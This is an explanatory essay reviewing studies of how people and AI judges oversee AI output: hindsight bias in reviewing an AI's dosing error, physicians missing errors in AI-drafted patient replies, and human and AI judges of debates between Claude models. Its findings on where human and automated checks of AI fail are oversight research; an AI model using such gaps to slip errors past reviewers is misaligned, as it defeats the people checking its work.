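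A fuller record might make hindsight bias worse. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* also found that knowing the outcome affected how physicians judged emergency care. It suggests that real case files could increase the effect, because a reviewer who knows the outcome was bad can search the file for signs of it. For example, a slightly odd heart tracing may look like an obvious warning afterwards, though it could have meant several things at the time.

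The same could happen when someone investigates an AI's mistake. If the hospital's AI recommends 500 mg and the patient is harmed, a reviewer will read its reasoning knowing that the dose was wrong. She may call it careless to assume healthy kidneys, even if the record showed no sign of kidney problems. To reduce this effect, she could ask a colleague to review the reasoning without knowing the outcome, and mix in cases where the dose was right.

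Physicians can also change their minds after seeing an AI's reasons. To check the fact-listing pipeline for clinical notes, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* had a physician grade the importance of ten facts that the pipeline had marked as critical and missing from a note. Before seeing the pipeline's grades, the physician rated only one of the facts critical. After seeing the grades and reasons, the physician accepted six as critical. One fact was a patient's two-day cough, which seemed minor until the physician considered it alongside signs of a calf problem. Together, they could indicate a blood clot in the lung.

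In that case, the AI's reasons seem to have helped the physician notice something real. The physician had first graded 24 facts quickly, in under eight minutes. But the physician was one of the researchers and could see the AI's answer the second time, so may have made some of the changes out of deference to the AI.

### Physicians checking an AI's drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) studied whether physicians notice errors in the first place. They asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

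- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

Twenty physicians reviewed AI-generated drafts that contained four errors. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only one corrected all four errors. *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, from the PcMED Project, reports that the physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty drafts. Yet 90% said the drafts were trustworthy. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine.

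The physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of both omissions and outright mistakes. AI judges of clinical notes were much worse at detecting omissions than false statements. People may not share this weakness, but the evidence is thin. There were only four errors, and the physicians missed most errors of every kind, so a difference between kinds would be hard to detect.

The tasks also differed. A physician who reads that a child has the classic signs of ketoacidosis can tell from medical training that a reply about stomach bugs is dangerous. An AI judge of a clinical note has to notice that the note leaves out one of the dozens of facts established in a long consultation. The physicians' detection rate is close to that of the two fact-listing methods on omissions, but this doesn't show that the methods are as good as a physician.

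*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* collects other results on how well people detect missing content, and they vary widely. In one study, clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. In another, twelve radiologists caught an average of 61.8% of missing words in reports. Missing words are easier to catch because a sentence without one often reads oddly.

The same paper cites a study in which clinicians and an automated reviewer checked the same AI-written notes. The clinicians reported errors in 6.2% of the notes, and the automated reviewer reported errors in 24.4%. The clinicians may have missed real errors, or the automated reviewer may have raised false alarms. Asking more clinicians might not settle which, because in another study ten of them agreed only modestly (0.24, where 1 is perfect) on whether an AI judge's warnings were genuine.

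Biro and colleagues scored the physicians' edits, so the study measured whether physicians detected and fixed an error, not whether they could explain it. The drafts seem to include errors from both faulty reasoning and missing evidence. The child's symptoms were in the message, so the reply about a stomach bug came from faulty reasoning. If the AI had learned the old vaccination advice in training, that error came from missing evidence. A physician could correct both drafts without considering why the AI had gone wrong.

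### People and AI models judging the same debates

Carro and colleagues gave human and AI judges debates on the same questions. Across five experiments, they recruited about 690 people online and kept the responses of 507. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the questions covered ten technologies that most people know little about, such as quantum computers and 3D-printed organs.

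The researchers measured each person's beliefs before the debate in two steps. The person first chose between a true and a false general statement, such as whether anyone had built an aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. About half chose the false one. The person then chose between two specific statements on the same subject and gave a confidence rating from 0 to 100. After reading three rounds of debate, or questioning a single AI in the consultancy group, the person answered the specific question again:

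| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 80 |
| Correct before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Correct after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence before | 58.2 | 57.4 |
| Average confidence after | 67.9 | 73.4 |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028). However, the debate group started ten points below the consultancy group and finished only nine points above it, and chance could easily produce that final gap with so few people. The changes of mind are better evidence that debate helped. After a debate, nearly five times as many people switched to the right answer as to the wrong one, while consultancy moved people about equally in both directions. Consultancy also raised people's confidence more than debate did, even though it did not improve their accuracy.

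After a debate, people's confidence still gave some indication of whether they were right. In the debate and group-discussion experiments combined, people were right 61.3% of the time, but 74.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 75. Discussing the debate with other participants barely changed accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

These gains are smaller than those in the earlier debates about hidden stories. Here, people had no verified quotations to rely on and had promised not to look anything up.

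The AI judges started with much more knowledge. The researchers tested them first as they were, then with an instruction to hold either the true or the false general belief, in equal numbers. These are the shares of correct answers before and after debate:

| AI judge | No instruction: before | No instruction: after | Given a belief: before | Given a belief: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | 53% | 54% |
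| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | 52% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% | 50% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% | 54% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | 52% | 51% |

Only three of these ten changes were statistically significant: GPT-5.2's gain without an instruction and the gains of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o with one. Much smaller models did worse. Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after reading the debates.

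The scores of models instructed to hold a belief are hard to compare with people's scores. The models were told to answer from the assigned point of view but to change their minds if the debate gave them strong reasons, so a model that kept giving the wrong answer may have been playing its assigned role rather than failing to follow the argument.

### Whether debate supplied the missing facts

Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate helps judges most when it gives them information they lack, and less when it has to change an existing belief. The human judges knew little about the topics and improved. The AI judges probably knew most of the facts from training, so they had less to learn. Those that answered wrongly after being instructed to hold a belief did so because of that belief.

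This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because the researchers never varied how much the same judges knew. People and AI models differ in many other ways, including how well they follow arguments. Carro and colleagues offer another explanation, that debate works best when the debaters are neither too close to the judge in ability nor too far ahead, but they did not vary that gap directly.

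The human results also fit the idea that debate changes beliefs. People who started with the false general belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, while those who started with the true one improved from 61.7% to 70.2%. The first group had more room to improve, but they were also slightly more confident in their original answers (61.2 against 55.3). But many of these beliefs may have been little more than guesses, in which case the debate could have given these people their first real facts on the subject.

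The debate about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s shows why it is hard to separate facts from arguments. The AI with the right answer said that Concorde began commercial service in 1976 and that a 1973 ban on supersonic flights over the United States had restricted "a functioning market". Its opponent replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. A person who had never heard of Concorde could pick the right answer after learning that it flew commercially, and someone who already knew this could pick it by rejecting the opponent's argument.

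The winning argument is also flawed. By its own dates, the ban came three years before the service began, so there was no functioning market to restrict yet. A judge could choose the right answer without noticing this. The study scored only which statement people chose, so it can't show whether they understood why the other side was wrong.

A follow-up experiment could give some people both sides' factual claims without the arguments. If they did as well as people who read the full debate, the facts would explain most of the gain. The researchers could also ask everyone to identify the mistake in the losing side's case and say whether it was a false factual claim or a bad inference.
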